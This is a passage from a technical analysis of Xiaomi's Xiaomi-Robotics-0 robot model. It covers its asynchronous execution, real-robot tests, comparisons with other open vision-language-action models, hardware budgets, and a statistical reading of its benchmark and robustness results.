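The fourth change, random masking of the prefix, appears on Xiaomi's project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* but not in the technical report. During training, the software hides some of the prefix actions at random and always leaves the last few visible. These visible actions still mark where the new movement has to begin, but the model has less of the old movement to copy. It is unclear whether Xiaomi used random masking in the models it tested on towels and Lego.

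### The Lego and towel tests

Xiaomi compared four robot controllers on its two tasks. One was π0.5, a competitor's model that Xiaomi trained on the same tasks with the same settings. The other three were versions of Xiaomi's own model: one that has the robot wait while the model computes, one with ordinary training-time chunking, and the full version with Xiaomi's fixes.

The Lego test used three structures each of 5, 10 and 20 bricks, and the robot took each structure apart three times. A further test, also run three times, used 34 bricks, some single and others in groups of two or three. That makes 30 trials and 417 bricks per controller. In the towel test, each controller did two continuous 30-minute runs with six different towels.

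| Controller | During computation | Towels per minute | Lego bricks sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Robot waits | About 1 | Slightly more |
| Xiaomi, synchronous | Robot waits | About 1 | Slightly more |
| Xiaomi, training-time chunking | Robot moves | About 1 | Slightly fewer |
| Xiaomi, full version | Robot moves | 1.2 | Slightly fewer |

The last column gives the share of bricks, not the speed. The full version sorted the most bricks per minute, and Xiaomi's synchronous version was also faster than π0.5. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the two moving versions to their slower reactions. The grippers grasp less precisely, tension builds up between fingers and bricks, and a brick can shoot out of the workspace. Xiaomi's remedies evidently didn't remove this disadvantage. Someone choosing between the versions would want to weigh a lost brick against a few seconds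 of waiting.

The towel result amounts to roughly 72 towels in an hour, compared with about 60 for each of the others. If towels were finished at random times, like calls arriving at a switchboard, a gap of 12 would be only about one standard deviation. Folding times are probably more regular, which would make the gap more convincing. But Xiaomi doesn't report the individual times or how much the two half-hour runs differed, and two runs are too few to show how much the result changes from day to day.

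Waiting for the model could by itself explain the synchronous version's lower throughput. At 1.2 towels per minute, each towel takes 50 seconds. Adding an 80-millisecond pause after every 10 steps would increase this to 62 seconds, or 0.97 towels per minute, which is close to the synchronous version's result.

The version with ordinary training-time chunking didn't wait, but it was no faster. If this robot also took 50 seconds for each successful towel, five attempts an hour hitting the two-minute limit would have cut its output to 60 towels an hour. That fits the repeated flinging Cai and colleagues observed. On this task, the benefit of continuous motion appears to have depended on keeping the robot from getting stuck.

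The comparison between the two asynchronous versions is the best evidence for Xiaomi's remedies, because both use the same model and kind of execution. But Xiaomi didn't add or remove the remedies one at a time, so the whole gain could come from the mask, the re-weighting, or a combination. The re-weighting might also have helped the synchronous version, which didn't use it. Xiaomi kept the asynchronous recipe when it adapted the successor to new tasks, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* doesn't compare the recipe with other ways of handling delay.

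The comparison with π0.5 is less informative about execution because the two models have different weights and training histories, and Xiaomi had already pre-trained its own model on its towel and Lego recordings. A version of π0.5 with real-time chunking would have been a stronger competitor.

### Putting earbuds into a case

The earbud task has 20 hours of data, about a seventeenth of what Xiaomi recorded for Lego. The robot has to put the small left and right earbuds into the correct slots and align them precisely.

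Xiaomi's project page shows the robot completing three sets in a row, but Xiaomi doesn't say how many attempts it made before the recording. A robot that succeeded with only 37% of sets would still complete three in a row in about one attempt in 20. The demonstration also doesn't include a synchronous version, so it doesn't help compare the execution methods.

### Other ways to cope with the delay

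*VLASH*, the method of Tang and colleagues, gives the model no prefix at all. It instead tells the model where the robot will be when the new chunk takes over. If actions are changes in position, the software adds the committed actions to the current state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+d} = s_t + \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} a_{t+i}$$

If a joint is at 0.50 radians and the next three actions each move it by 0.02, the model receives 0.56. In training, the software keeps the images from time $t$ but shifts the state and the target actions by a random number of steps. The same images then appear with several different target actions, and the model has to use the state to choose among them.

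On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 96.8% of the time without delay. With *VLASH*, it succeeded 97.2% of the time at a delay of one step, 97.1% at two and 94.6% at three. The differences were much larger in fast games. A robot returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves with *VLASH* and none with real-time chunking or synchronous execution. In whack-a-mole, it averaged 28.8 hits with *VLASH*, 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with synchronous execution. Tang and colleagues compared *VLASH* with the original form of real-time chunking, which adds latency, and not with the training-time version that Xiaomi built on.

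The idea would be easy to try in Xiaomi's model because the state enters only the action module. Without a prefix, the model would also have no past actions to copy. But the state includes only positions, not speeds, so two chunks could meet at the same point while moving in different directions. A prefix of several actions helps to prevent this.

Both methods still rely on old images. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the actions a model generates given an old image and a prefix from those it would have generated given a current image. The two can differ even when the new chunk joins the previous one perfectly. If a towel slips during the computation, the new chunk can't reflect that.

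A method called A2C2 addresses this by adding a small network that runs at every step and adjusts the next planned action using the latest images. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared A2C2 with the other methods on the same small model, SmolVLA. The table gives approximate success rates on LIBERO, with 400 trials for each figure and a range where two versions differed.

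| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switching without a prefix | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking, original | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, training-time | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| *VLASH*, trained for long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 did best at delays of four steps or more, while the original form of real-time chunking was narrowly ahead at delays of up to two. Xiaomi's delay of three steps lies between these ranges. The *VLASH* figures are probably too favourable, because the software used the robot's true future states from recordings, and a real robot wouldn't know its future states. A2C2 increased the computation per chunk by 75%.

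The ranking changed with the task. Training-time chunking lost little performance as the delay grew in simulated games with fast motion, but it did badly at long delays on LIBERO. Agouzoul suggests that SmolVLA's longer chunks may put prefix methods at a disadvantage. None of these tests included Xiaomi's mask or its other remedies, so they can't show whether Xiaomi's version would have performed better.

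*FlashVLA* (2026) shortens the delay itself by streaming actions out of the model as it decodes them. On LIBERO, this cut the average time per step from 53.8 to 22.1 milliseconds compared with a synchronous π0.5, and success rose slightly, from 96.9% to 97.8%, at a delay of one step. Its developers attribute its tolerance of longer delays to causal attention between groups of actions, and the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Xiaomi's experience suggests that causal attention also carries a risk, because its ordinary form gave every later action direct access to the prefix.

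*DASH* lets the VLM run at its own pace, separately from the module that generates actions. Generating new actions then takes 50 milliseconds whatever the size of the VLM, but the information from the VLM may be out of date. Across 50 simulated tasks, this did slightly worse than waiting for the VLM when the developers trained the action module only on up-to-date information. Training the module on information as old as it would receive on the robot raised the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points. Xiaomi's two networks already communicate through a cache, so they could be separated in a similar way. The action module would have to learn to work with an old cache, which Xiaomi doesn't currently train it to do.

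## Choosing between this design and other open models

Open robot models use very different methods to produce actions from a VLM, and the method largely determines a model's delay and memory needs. Benchmark scores are a poor basis for choosing between these methods, because each developer also picked its own VLM, robot data and training schedule. Experiments that change one factor at a time suggest that the way the VLM connects to the part that generates actions affects success less than the choice of VLM does, and far less than adding a wrist camera does.

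### How the other models are built

OpenVLA, released in 2024, is a single network of about 7 billion parameters with no action module. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) lists its parts as two image encoders (DINOv2 and SigLIP), a small projector that turns their output into tokens, and a language model. OpenVLA represents an action for one arm as seven numbers, rounds each to one of 256 values, and outputs it as a token. In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) start their experiments from a small copy of this design, in which rarely used text tokens stand for the 256 values.

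Later models generate actions with a second network. π0 combines PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, with a 300-million-parameter network that Physical Intelligence calls the action expert. At every layer, the tokens of both networks share one attention operation. A mask divides them into three blocks: the images and instruction, then the robot's state, then the noisy actions. Tokens can attend only to their own block and earlier ones. The actions therefore never influence the VLM, and the software can cache the VLM's keys and values, as in Xiaomi's model. Within the last block, however, every action attends to every other, which Xiaomi's causal mask prevents. π0.5 uses the same VLM and also connects the two networks layer by layer.

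*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VLA, which combines π0's mask with a VLM from the Qwen family and predicts 50 actions at a time. Its VLM also learns to match the output of a separate model that estimates depth.

*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose language model has the same depth and width as Xiaomi's. In each layer of the action module, the action tokens first attend to one another, then use a separate cross-attention step to attend to the keys and values of the matching VLM layer. Small learned matrices convert those keys and values to the module's own width, so its head size can differ from the VLM's, whereas in Xiaomi's model the two must match. The attention weights sum to one separately in each step, so attention to neighbouring actions doesn't reduce attention to the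 images.

Two other models connect the VLM to the action module at a single point. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, built for humanoid robots, uses a diffusion transformer that receives the VLM's output and the robot's state. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a module that puts the VLM's hidden states and the noisy actions into one sequence, in which all tokens attend to one another. This module has as many layers as Xiaomi's but more than four times as many parameters.

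X-VLA, another open flow-matching model, differs mainly in that it learns separate sets of prompt vectors to adapt to different robots. The table omits X-VLA and compares the other designs. A dash marks a detail that doesn't apply or is unclear.

| Model | VLM | Action module | What the module reads | Does the module's loss train the VLM? | Form of the actions | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
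| OpenVLA | One network, 7 billion | None | – | – | One token per number | Weights, code |
| π0 | PaliGemma, 3 billion | 0.3 billion | Every layer | Yes | Flow matching | Weights, code |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | About 1 billion, 32 layers | The VLM's output | – | Denoising | Weights, code |
| LingBot-VLA | Qwen2.5-VL | – | Every layer | Apparently | Flow matching | Weights, code, test data |
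| MolmoAct2 | Molmo2-ER, 4.4 billion | 0.62 billion, 36 layers | Every layer | Only in fine-tuning | Flow matching or tokens | Weights, code, training data |
| Qwen-VLA | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 1.15 billion, 16 layers | The VLM's hidden states | Yes | Flow matching | Public repository |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Qwen3-VL, 4.4 billion | 0.27 billion (estimate), 16 layers | Last 16 of 36 layers | Only in post-training | Flow matching | Weights, code |

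The size of GR00T's module is approximate because it is the difference between two rounded totals. In all the two-part models, information passes from the VLM to the action module but not back.

A company may be able to download a model's weights without being allowed to use them in a product. Xiaomi's pre-trained weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits product use. According to NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* announcement, the GR00T N1.7 licence also allows production use. NVIDIA presents this as removing an earlier obstacle for users. For the other models, a company should check the terms of both the robot model and its underlying VLM.

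### One network or separate weights

A single network is the simplest design to train. Actions are more tokens, so the same software and loss work for both text and movement, and no new module has to learn from random weights. Fang and colleagues use this method in the first stage of training MolmoAct2, which learns actions as tokens for 200,000 steps before they attach the action module.

OpenVLA's main drawback is speed, because it must load about 14 GB of weights for every token. A two-armed robot needs 14 tokens for each control step, so loading the weights takes about 200 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, which is as long as six control steps.

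MolmoAct2 allows a fairer comparison because the same trained model can produce actions with either its action module or tokens. On an Nvidia H100 data-centre card, it completed about 56 actions per second with the module and 14 with tokens, or about 179 and 706 milliseconds for a chunk of ten actions. Tokens were slower even though MolmoAct2, unlike OpenVLA, compresses its chunks.

Leaving out the action module saves little memory in return. In Xiaomi's model, it would reduce the weights by about 6%.

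Separate weights may also help a model learn movements faster. Wu, Liao and colleagues added an action network to their OpenVLA-style baseline and trained each version for 10,000 steps on the same data. On one of LIBERO's four task sets, success rose from 19.8% to 30.2% with a two-layer network and to 64.4% with a twelve-layer one. The VLM stayed the same, but the twelve-layer network also received 16 tokens instead of 1, so depth may not explain the whole gain. The baseline is also unusually weak. OpenVLA itself, which was first trained extensively on robot data, succeeds more than 80% of the time on these tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning from a small amount of data than about how good a single network can become.

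Separate weights for the VLM and the action module let a developer freeze the VLM or block the action module's gradients from reaching it, which isn't possible when the same weights produce both words and actions. The separation alone doesn't preserve the VLM's knowledge. In π0 and Qwen-VLA, for example, the action module's loss changes the VLM throughout joint training.

### Many layers or a single output

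An action module that reads only the VLM's output can have any number of layers and work with almost any VLM. This flexibility is becoming more useful as VLM architectures change. Most layers of Qwen3.5, the VLM in Qwen-VLA, use linear attention, which condenses all earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size instead of storing a key and a value for each. Those layers have no ordinary KV cache for an action module to attend to. Xiaomi would have to change its design to use this newer VLM, for example by having the action module read only the layers that still use ordinary attention.

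The disadvantage is that one layer's output must contain everything the module needs. It has been hard to tell from published models how much this matters, but two groups have tested it while keeping the VLM and the data fixed.

Fang and colleagues trained three versions of MolmoAct2 on LIBERO. The version that received the VLM's hidden states averaged 94.0%, and the one that attended to the keys and values of every layer averaged 95.9%. On LIBERO's long tasks, they scored 87.0% and 89.8%. If each average comes from 2,000 trials, as in their other LIBERO tests, the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, although retraining the models could shift either figure.

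Their third version is the closest to Xiaomi's. It kept the VLM's eight key-value heads separate and paired each with a head in the action module, whereas the best version mixed all eight before dividing them again. The separate heads averaged 94.8%, so Xiaomi might gain a little by adding a learned conversion between its two networks. The conversion would run only once per chunk, because the VLM's keys and values stay the same in every flow-matching step.

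The connection made even less difference in experiments by Wu, Liao and colleagues. They compared three designs using Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller relative of Xiaomi's VLM. The loosest gave the action module only the VLM's output for 16 extra tokens. The tightest let the action module attend to every VLM layer, as in π0. The third also connected every layer but placed learned tokens between the two networks as a buffer. On LIBERO-Plus, where the camera, lighting, wording and other conditions differ from those in training, the three designs succeeded 53.7%, 55.4% and 56.2% of the time, respectively.

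Each figure comes from about 2,500 trials, so the first gap of 1.7 points is only slightly larger than the statistical error. Connecting every layer also had mixed effects, helping when the robot started in an unfamiliar position (51.7% against 42.0%) but hurting when the lighting changed (68.5% against 75.0%).

The same series of experiments included changes that had nothing to do with the connection, and most of them had a much larger effect:

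| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to every VLM layer instead of reading 16 output tokens | 53.7% | 55.4% |
| Adding learned tokens between the networks | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Replacing Qwen3-VL-2B with Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.7% | 64.8% |
| Adding a wrist camera | 56.2% | 80.5% |
| Giving the VLM the robot's state | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Adding a loss that emphasizes slow, smooth movement | 87.7% | 93.1% |

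Much of the wrist camera's benefit came from trials in which the main camera had moved, where success rose from 11.8% to 64.9%. A laboratory with fixed cameras would gain less. But given the table, it is hard to justify choosing a model for its connection if that means accepting a weaker VLM or doing without a camera.

The effect of the VLM also shrinks as the rest of the model improves. PaliGemma, the VLM in π0, scored only 18.9% in this comparison, far behind both Qwen models, but none of the VLMs had been trained on robot data, whereas π0 and π0.5 have been trained on a great deal of it. After Wu, Liao and colleagues adopted all their improvements, their model averaged 96.7% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with a 0.8-billion-parameter VLM and 98.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The inconsistent rankings in *VLM4VLA* also suggest giving the VLM less weight when choosing a model.

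The experiments also showed that giving the state of the robot's body to the VLM worked better than giving the action module a record of past actions, which reached 83.4%. This comparison doesn't directly test Xiaomi's arrangement, in which the action module receives the current state, but it fits Xiaomi's experience with models that copy their own past actions.

A single connection can also be slow, depending on what the action module does with the VLM's output. Xiaomi's module processes 32 tokens per pass and only looks up the VLM's keys and values. Qwen-VLA's module takes the VLM's tokens into its own sequence, where they attend to the noisy actions and so change in every pass. With 300 VLM tokens, 30 actions and five passes, its 16 layers need about

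$$2 \times 1.13 \text{ billion} \times 330 \times 5 \approx 3.7 \text{ trillion operations}$$

That is more computation than Xiaomi's whole model needs, including its VLM. At 60 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate for an RTX 4090, the module alone would take about 60 milliseconds.

### A small or a large action module

Large action modules are slower mainly because of their depth. MolmoAct2's module makes ten passes through 36 layers, or 360 sequential steps per chunk, while Xiaomi's takes 80. MolmoAct2 needs 179 milliseconds per chunk on an H100. Xiaomi's model needs 80 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a much cheaper card that loads weights about a third as fast. The two measurements used different software and images, so the ratio isn't exact, but the model with fewer steps is faster, as one would expect.

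The number of parameters explains little of this. Loading MolmoAct2's action module ten times moves about 12 GB, which takes an H100 around 4 milliseconds. Fang and colleagues found that much of the time went into starting thousands of small operations on the graphics card. They recorded the sequence once with Nvidia's CUDA Graphs and replayed it for each chunk, which roughly doubled the speed, from about 27 to 56 actions per second. This is worth trying on a slow model before looking for a smaller one. Reducing the number of passes would also help, but could make the movements worse.

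A large module also has more to learn from scratch. *Qwen-VLA* therefore first trains the module without images, teaching it to produce whole trajectories from the instruction and a short text describing the robot, its number of arms and its control frequency. The module learns where the objects are only after this stage.

One useful training method adds very little computation when the module is small. For each recorded chunk, the software can run the VLM once and then train the module on several versions of the chunk with different amounts of noise. In MolmoAct2, going from one version to eight raised the LIBERO average from 94.2% to 95.9%. In Xiaomi's model, each extra version would add less than 1% to the computation for an example, because the VLM accounts for nearly all of the computation. Its successor already uses four versions per chunk. Someone post-training Xiaomi-Robotics-0 could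 add this method without changing the architecture.

It is less clear how much a large module improves the success rate. The improvement from two layers to twelve in Wu, Liao and colleagues' experiments suggests that a very small network is not enough when it must extract information from a VLM. It doesn't show that 36 layers are better than 16, or that a billion parameters are better than 250 million. Zhou and colleagues' work with a 5-million-parameter network suggests that generating movement itself needs very little capacity. No published experiment varies module size in a model like Xiaomi's while keeping everything else the same.

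How much the VLM forgets depends on the data and the gradients, not on the module's size. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned MolmoAct2 on LIBERO, blocking the gradients hardly changed its success rate (97.1% against 97.2%), so they left the gradients unblocked. They didn't report whether the fine-tuned model could still answer questions about images.

### One graphics card, two arms and 20 hours of recordings

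Suppose a laboratory has one RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory, a robot with two arms and 20 hours of demonstrations. Running any of these models takes two bytes of memory per parameter. Training with the usual optimizer, Adam, takes about 16, because for each weight the software also stores a gradient, two running averages and a more precise copy. The table gives the resulting minimum in gigabytes, excluding the intermediate results that training also stores.

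| Model | Run | Train only the action module | Train everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 6 | 20 | 48 |
| π0 | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 9 | 13 | 75 |
| MolmoAct2 | 10 | 19 | 81 |
| Qwen-VLA | 10 | 26 | 82 |

The card has enough memory to run all five models but not to fully train any of them. This rules out Xiaomi's standard post-training, which updates both networks. If the laboratory freezes the VLM and trains only the action module, Xiaomi and π0 have an advantage because their action modules are small.

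That is probably not the best way to use the card, though. In MolmoAct2's LIBERO tests, training only the action module averaged 93.1%, LoRA averaged 96.3%, and training everything averaged 97.2%. LoRA needs only slightly more memory for weights than running the model does, although storing the VLM's intermediate results takes additional memory. The laboratory may have to add LoRA to Xiaomi's code itself and use small batches.

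Time is the other constraint. Twenty hours at 30 steps per second make 2.16 million training examples. Xiaomi's post-training went through the Lego data about twice, which here would mean 4.3 million examples. If training takes about six operations per parameter and token, with 300 tokens per example, then at 60 trillion operations per second the card needs

$$\frac{4.3 \text{ million} \times 6 \times 4.4 \text{ billion} \times 300}{60 \text{ trillion}} \approx 570{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

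or between six and seven days. A failed run would cost another week. Wu, Lu and colleagues report that their software processes 261 examples per second on eight data-centre graphics cards with a somewhat smaller model. At that rate, the same training would take less than five hours. Renting such a machine for a day is likely to be the better choice, and it removes the memory limit, so the laboratory can train the whole model and keep its own card for running the robot.

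If training is done elsewhere, the main reason to choose Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is that inference takes 80 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and the robot can keep moving in the meantime. The earbud demonstration also used 20 hours of recordings. MolmoAct2 would probably take more than 179 milliseconds on the same card. At 30 steps per second, even 179 milliseconds would require a prefix of six actions, the longest that Xiaomi trained for. With MolmoAct2, the robot would have to wait after each chunk or use something like the original real-time chunking, which adds its own delay. For a task that needs quick, continuous movement, Xiaomi's model is the better place to start.

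The strongest reason to choose another model is the robot it will run on. Wu, Lu and colleagues post-trained four models on the same demonstrations for 100 tasks on several two-armed robots. On a robot from AgileX, π0.5 succeeded 17.2% of the time and GR00T N1.6 only 3.3%. On the Galaxea R1 Pro, both succeeded about 14% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of Galaxea data in GR00T's pre-training. If they are right, pre-training on data from a particular robot can make up for a large difference between two models.

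Xiaomi recorded 738 hours of two-armed manipulation, all of it with Lego and towels. LingBot-VLA's training data includes about 20,000 hours from nine types of two-armed robot, including the AgileX, which, like the robot in Xiaomi's tests, has two six-jointed arms and three cameras. In a comparison on eight tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 with 130. A laboratory that owns one of those nine robots should try LingBot-VLA first. A laboratory with a pair of YAM arms, a cheaper type, should start with MolmoAct2, whose developers recorded 720 hours on them and released a model tuned for that robot.

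A model may still be worth choosing if it wasn't pre-trained on the robot you have. Wu, Liao and colleagues pre-trained their model on recordings from a single arm, then adapted it to two arms by replacing only the layers that take in the robot's state and output its actions. After training on 50 demonstrations per task, it cleared a table in 11 of 20 attempts and lifted a basket in 15. π0, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 10 and 13.

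MolmoAct2 is also the safer choice for a robot that has to follow many different instructions. Its developers released all their training data, so a laboratory can mix some of the original images and text into its own training to limit forgetting. With Xiaomi's model, the laboratory would have to assemble its own mixture.

π0 is attractive for a group that has never trained a robot model. Hugging Face's *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)* page offers it as a base for fine-tuning and includes a ready-made training command for LeRobot, the company's robotics library. The example command uses batches of only four. GR00T N1.7 makes most sense for a humanoid, although NVIDIA may soon move on from this design. GamesBeat's *Nvidia expands open model families for agentic, physical and healthcare AI* reports that the company has previewed GR00T N2, a "world action model", the type of model that learns to predict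 future images along with actions.

How the laboratory divides its 20 hours may matter as much as which model it picks. The best average in the 100-task comparison was 17%, with 130 demonstrations per task. If a demonstration takes a minute, the laboratory can collect 1,200 in 20 hours, which is about nine times as many as that if it trains on a single task, but only 120 per task if it trains on ten.

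The laboratory can also convert its recordings to the format of any model in the table, provided they include the commands, joint positions and gripper positions at every time step, along with camera views from both wrists and of the whole scene. With rented graphics cards, it could then post-train both Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and the model with the most prior training on its robot, and compare how well they control it.

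## Judging the benchmark results

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best average on every simulated benchmark that Xiaomi reported when it released the model. On a harder set of simulated tasks that academics released in July 2026, it succeeded 4.18% of the time and finished well behind π0.5, which it had beaten on LIBERO. Both results are probably sound, because the tests measure different things, but neither reveals much about the mixture-of-transformers architecture.

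### The three benchmarks Xiaomi chose

LIBERO has four sets of ten tasks. The Spatial set changes where the objects are, the Object set changes which objects appear, and the Goal set changes what the robot must do in the same scene. The Long set contains tasks with several steps. Developers usually run 50 trials per task, or 2,000 in all. The model is tested on the same tasks it was trained on, with small differences in starting positions.

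CALVIN tests a simulated arm on 1,000 chains of five instructions. The score is the average number of tasks the arm completes per chain before its first failure, so 5 is perfect. ABC→D is the harder version because its training data leave out the test environment.

SimplerEnv tests the Google Robot in two settings. Visual matching makes the simulation look as much like the real scene as possible, and variant aggregation adds random visual changes. The benchmark also tests the WidowX arm on four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

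The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* compares the model with 11 others on LIBERO and with a similar number on each of the other two benchmarks. The table shows the best competing model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.7% | 98.2% (EO-1) |
| CALVIN, ABCD→D | 4.80 tasks | 4.67 tasks (FLOWER) |
| CALVIN, ABC→D | 4.75 tasks | 4.53 tasks (FLOWER) |
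| SimplerEnv, Google Robot, visual matching | 85.5% | 76.5% (EO-1) |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot, variant aggregation | 74.7% | 63.0% (EO-1) |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 79.2% | 72.7% (EO-1) |

EO-1 and FLOWER are both robot models from 2025. For scale, π0.5 scores 96.9% on LIBERO and OpenVLA 76.5%.

Xiaomi's scores come from five separately tuned checkpoints. Most developers also tune for each benchmark, and doing so may not inflate the scores much. *StarVLA-α* trained one model on LIBERO, SimplerEnv and two other benchmarks together, and that model scored within two points of the separately tuned versions on LIBERO and SimplerEnv. But someone who downloads the pre-trained model shouldn't expect any of Xiaomi's scores before tuning it.

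### How large a gap has to be

Each trial succeeds or fails, so a success rate depends partly on luck. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $n$ trials, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two models' scores have standard errors $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$. A gap about as large as its standard error could easily be due to chance, but a gap three times its standard error is hard to explain by chance.

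Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in 98.7% of 2,000 LIBERO trials, which means it failed 26 times. EO-1 scored 98.2%, or 36 failures if it also had 2,000 trials. The gap of 0.5 points has a standard error of 0.4, so the two models are effectively tied. Xiaomi's lead comes from the Long set, where it scores 97.2% and EO-1 scores 94.8%. EO-1 is slightly ahead on the Spatial and Goal sets. Xiaomi's lead over π0.5 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

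The WidowX gap looks much larger, but it rests on far fewer trials. Xiaomi doesn't state how many it ran. Its four task scores are 95.8%, 62.5%, 75.0% and 83.3%, which correspond to 23, 15, 18 and 20 successes out of 24. Several other models' scores in the same table also fit 24ths. If each task had 24 trials, the average of 79.2% is 76 successes out of 96, and

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.792 \times 0.208}{96}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

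EO-1's scores fit multiples of 1/11 instead, so it may have had as few as 44 trials, which would give a standard error of 6.7 points. The 6.5-point gap would then be smaller than its standard error of 7.9 points. Even if EO-1 had 96 trials, the gap would be only about one standard error.

The Google Robot gaps are wider, at 9.0 and 11.7 points, but they depend heavily on one task, in which the robot has to open a drawer and put an apple in it. In the visual matching setting, Xiaomi's model succeeds at this task 75.0% of the time and EO-1 52.8%, which accounts for more than half of the difference between their averages. They are less than a point apart on picking up a Coke can.

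CALVIN provides the clearest win. If $p_k$ is the share of chains in which the robot completes at least $k$ tasks, the average number completed is the sum of the five shares. For Xiaomi's model on ABC→D, this is

$$1.000 + 0.983 + 0.960 + 0.926 + 0.881 = 4.75$$

With 1,000 chains, Xiaomi-Robotics-0's lead of 0.22 tasks per chain over FLOWER is about five standard errors. Chains magnify small differences in reliability. Xiaomi's model finishes all five tasks in 88.1% of chains and FLOWER in 77.8%, but success rates of 97.5% and 95.1% on each task would produce those results.

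These calculations account for chance in the trials but not for differences between training runs of the same model. They also assume that the published numbers are right, and some can't be. EO-1's four LIBERO scores average 98.4%, but Xiaomi's table lists 98.2%. FLOWER's printed shares add up to 4.74 and 4.49 tasks, while its printed averages are 4.67 and 4.53. If 4.74 is correct, Xiaomi's lead on ABCD→D shrinks by about half, to just under two standard errors.

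The scores of rival models can be uncertain by much more than that. Xiaomi's table lists π0 with a success rate of 69.2% on WidowX, while *StarVLA-α* reports 27.1%. This flow-matching version of π0 beats the token-based FAST version in Xiaomi's table but loses to it in *StarVLA-α*, where the FAST version scores 39.5%. The most likely reason is that different groups tuned π0 differently for this benchmark. A rival's low score may therefore reflect its tuning more than its ability, so the WidowX results are weak evidence that flow matching works better than tokens.

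### The same tasks with the camera moved

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, an outside group (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested Xiaomi's LIBERO model and five other released models, each in three complete runs of 2,000 trials. Xiaomi's model had the highest average, 98.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, so the published 98.7% is believable. But all six models were within 1.6 points of one another, and Wang and colleagues label the Xiaomi entry "pending verification" and leave it out of their strict rankings.

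They then ran the same models on LIBERO-Plus, which changes one thing about each LIBERO scene at a time. Fei, Wang and colleagues built this benchmark in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) to test whether high scores reflect real competence. Among the models they tested, which didn't include Xiaomi's, success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rates for three models and the number of variants of each kind that *DIVA* (2026) lists.

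| What changes | Variants | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary LIBERO) | – | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 40.2% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 55.6% | 75.1% | 38.4% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 75.9% | 86.5% | 74.9% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 86.8% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 89.0% | 86.0% | 83.9% |
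| Background | 1,076 | 90.4% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.5% | 96.8% | 94.9% |

The success rate of Xiaomi's model falls by more than half when the camera moves. The 30-point gap to π0.5 is about 18 standard errors, too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues explain that new lighting changes only how the scene looks, whereas a new viewpoint changes the relation between a position in the image and the movement that reaches it. A model can score almost perfectly on ordinary LIBERO by learning that relation for one camera position.

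Such a large loss is avoidable. *E0.5* (2026), which describes a model built on networks for 3D vision, reports 84.4% with moved cameras and 88.8% over all 10,030 variants, also without training on them. Xiaomi's results, weighted the same way, average about 74.5%. A laboratory that uses Xiaomi's model should fix its cameras in place. After tuning the model, it could also shift the scene camera by a few centimetres and run some trials to see how much its version depends on the exact view.

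The high score for reworded instructions needs careful interpretation, because a model that ignores the instruction will also do well when the wording changes. Fei and colleagues found that one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did almost as well on the Object set with no instruction at all. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, models usually carried out the original task, and success fell nearly to zero.

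Wording has some effect on Xiaomi's model. On LIBERO-Para, a separate set of 4,092 paraphrased instructions, Wang and colleagues found that it succeeded 75.7% of the time, 22 points less than on ordinary LIBERO but still more than π0.5 (71.3%). Xiaomi's efforts to preserve the VLM's language ability may have helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Notes and arrows in the picture

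A robot may also see text or signs that seem to tell it what to do. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added written notes, arrows, gestures, machine-readable codes and other such cues to LIBERO's camera images. It tested seven models, including Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

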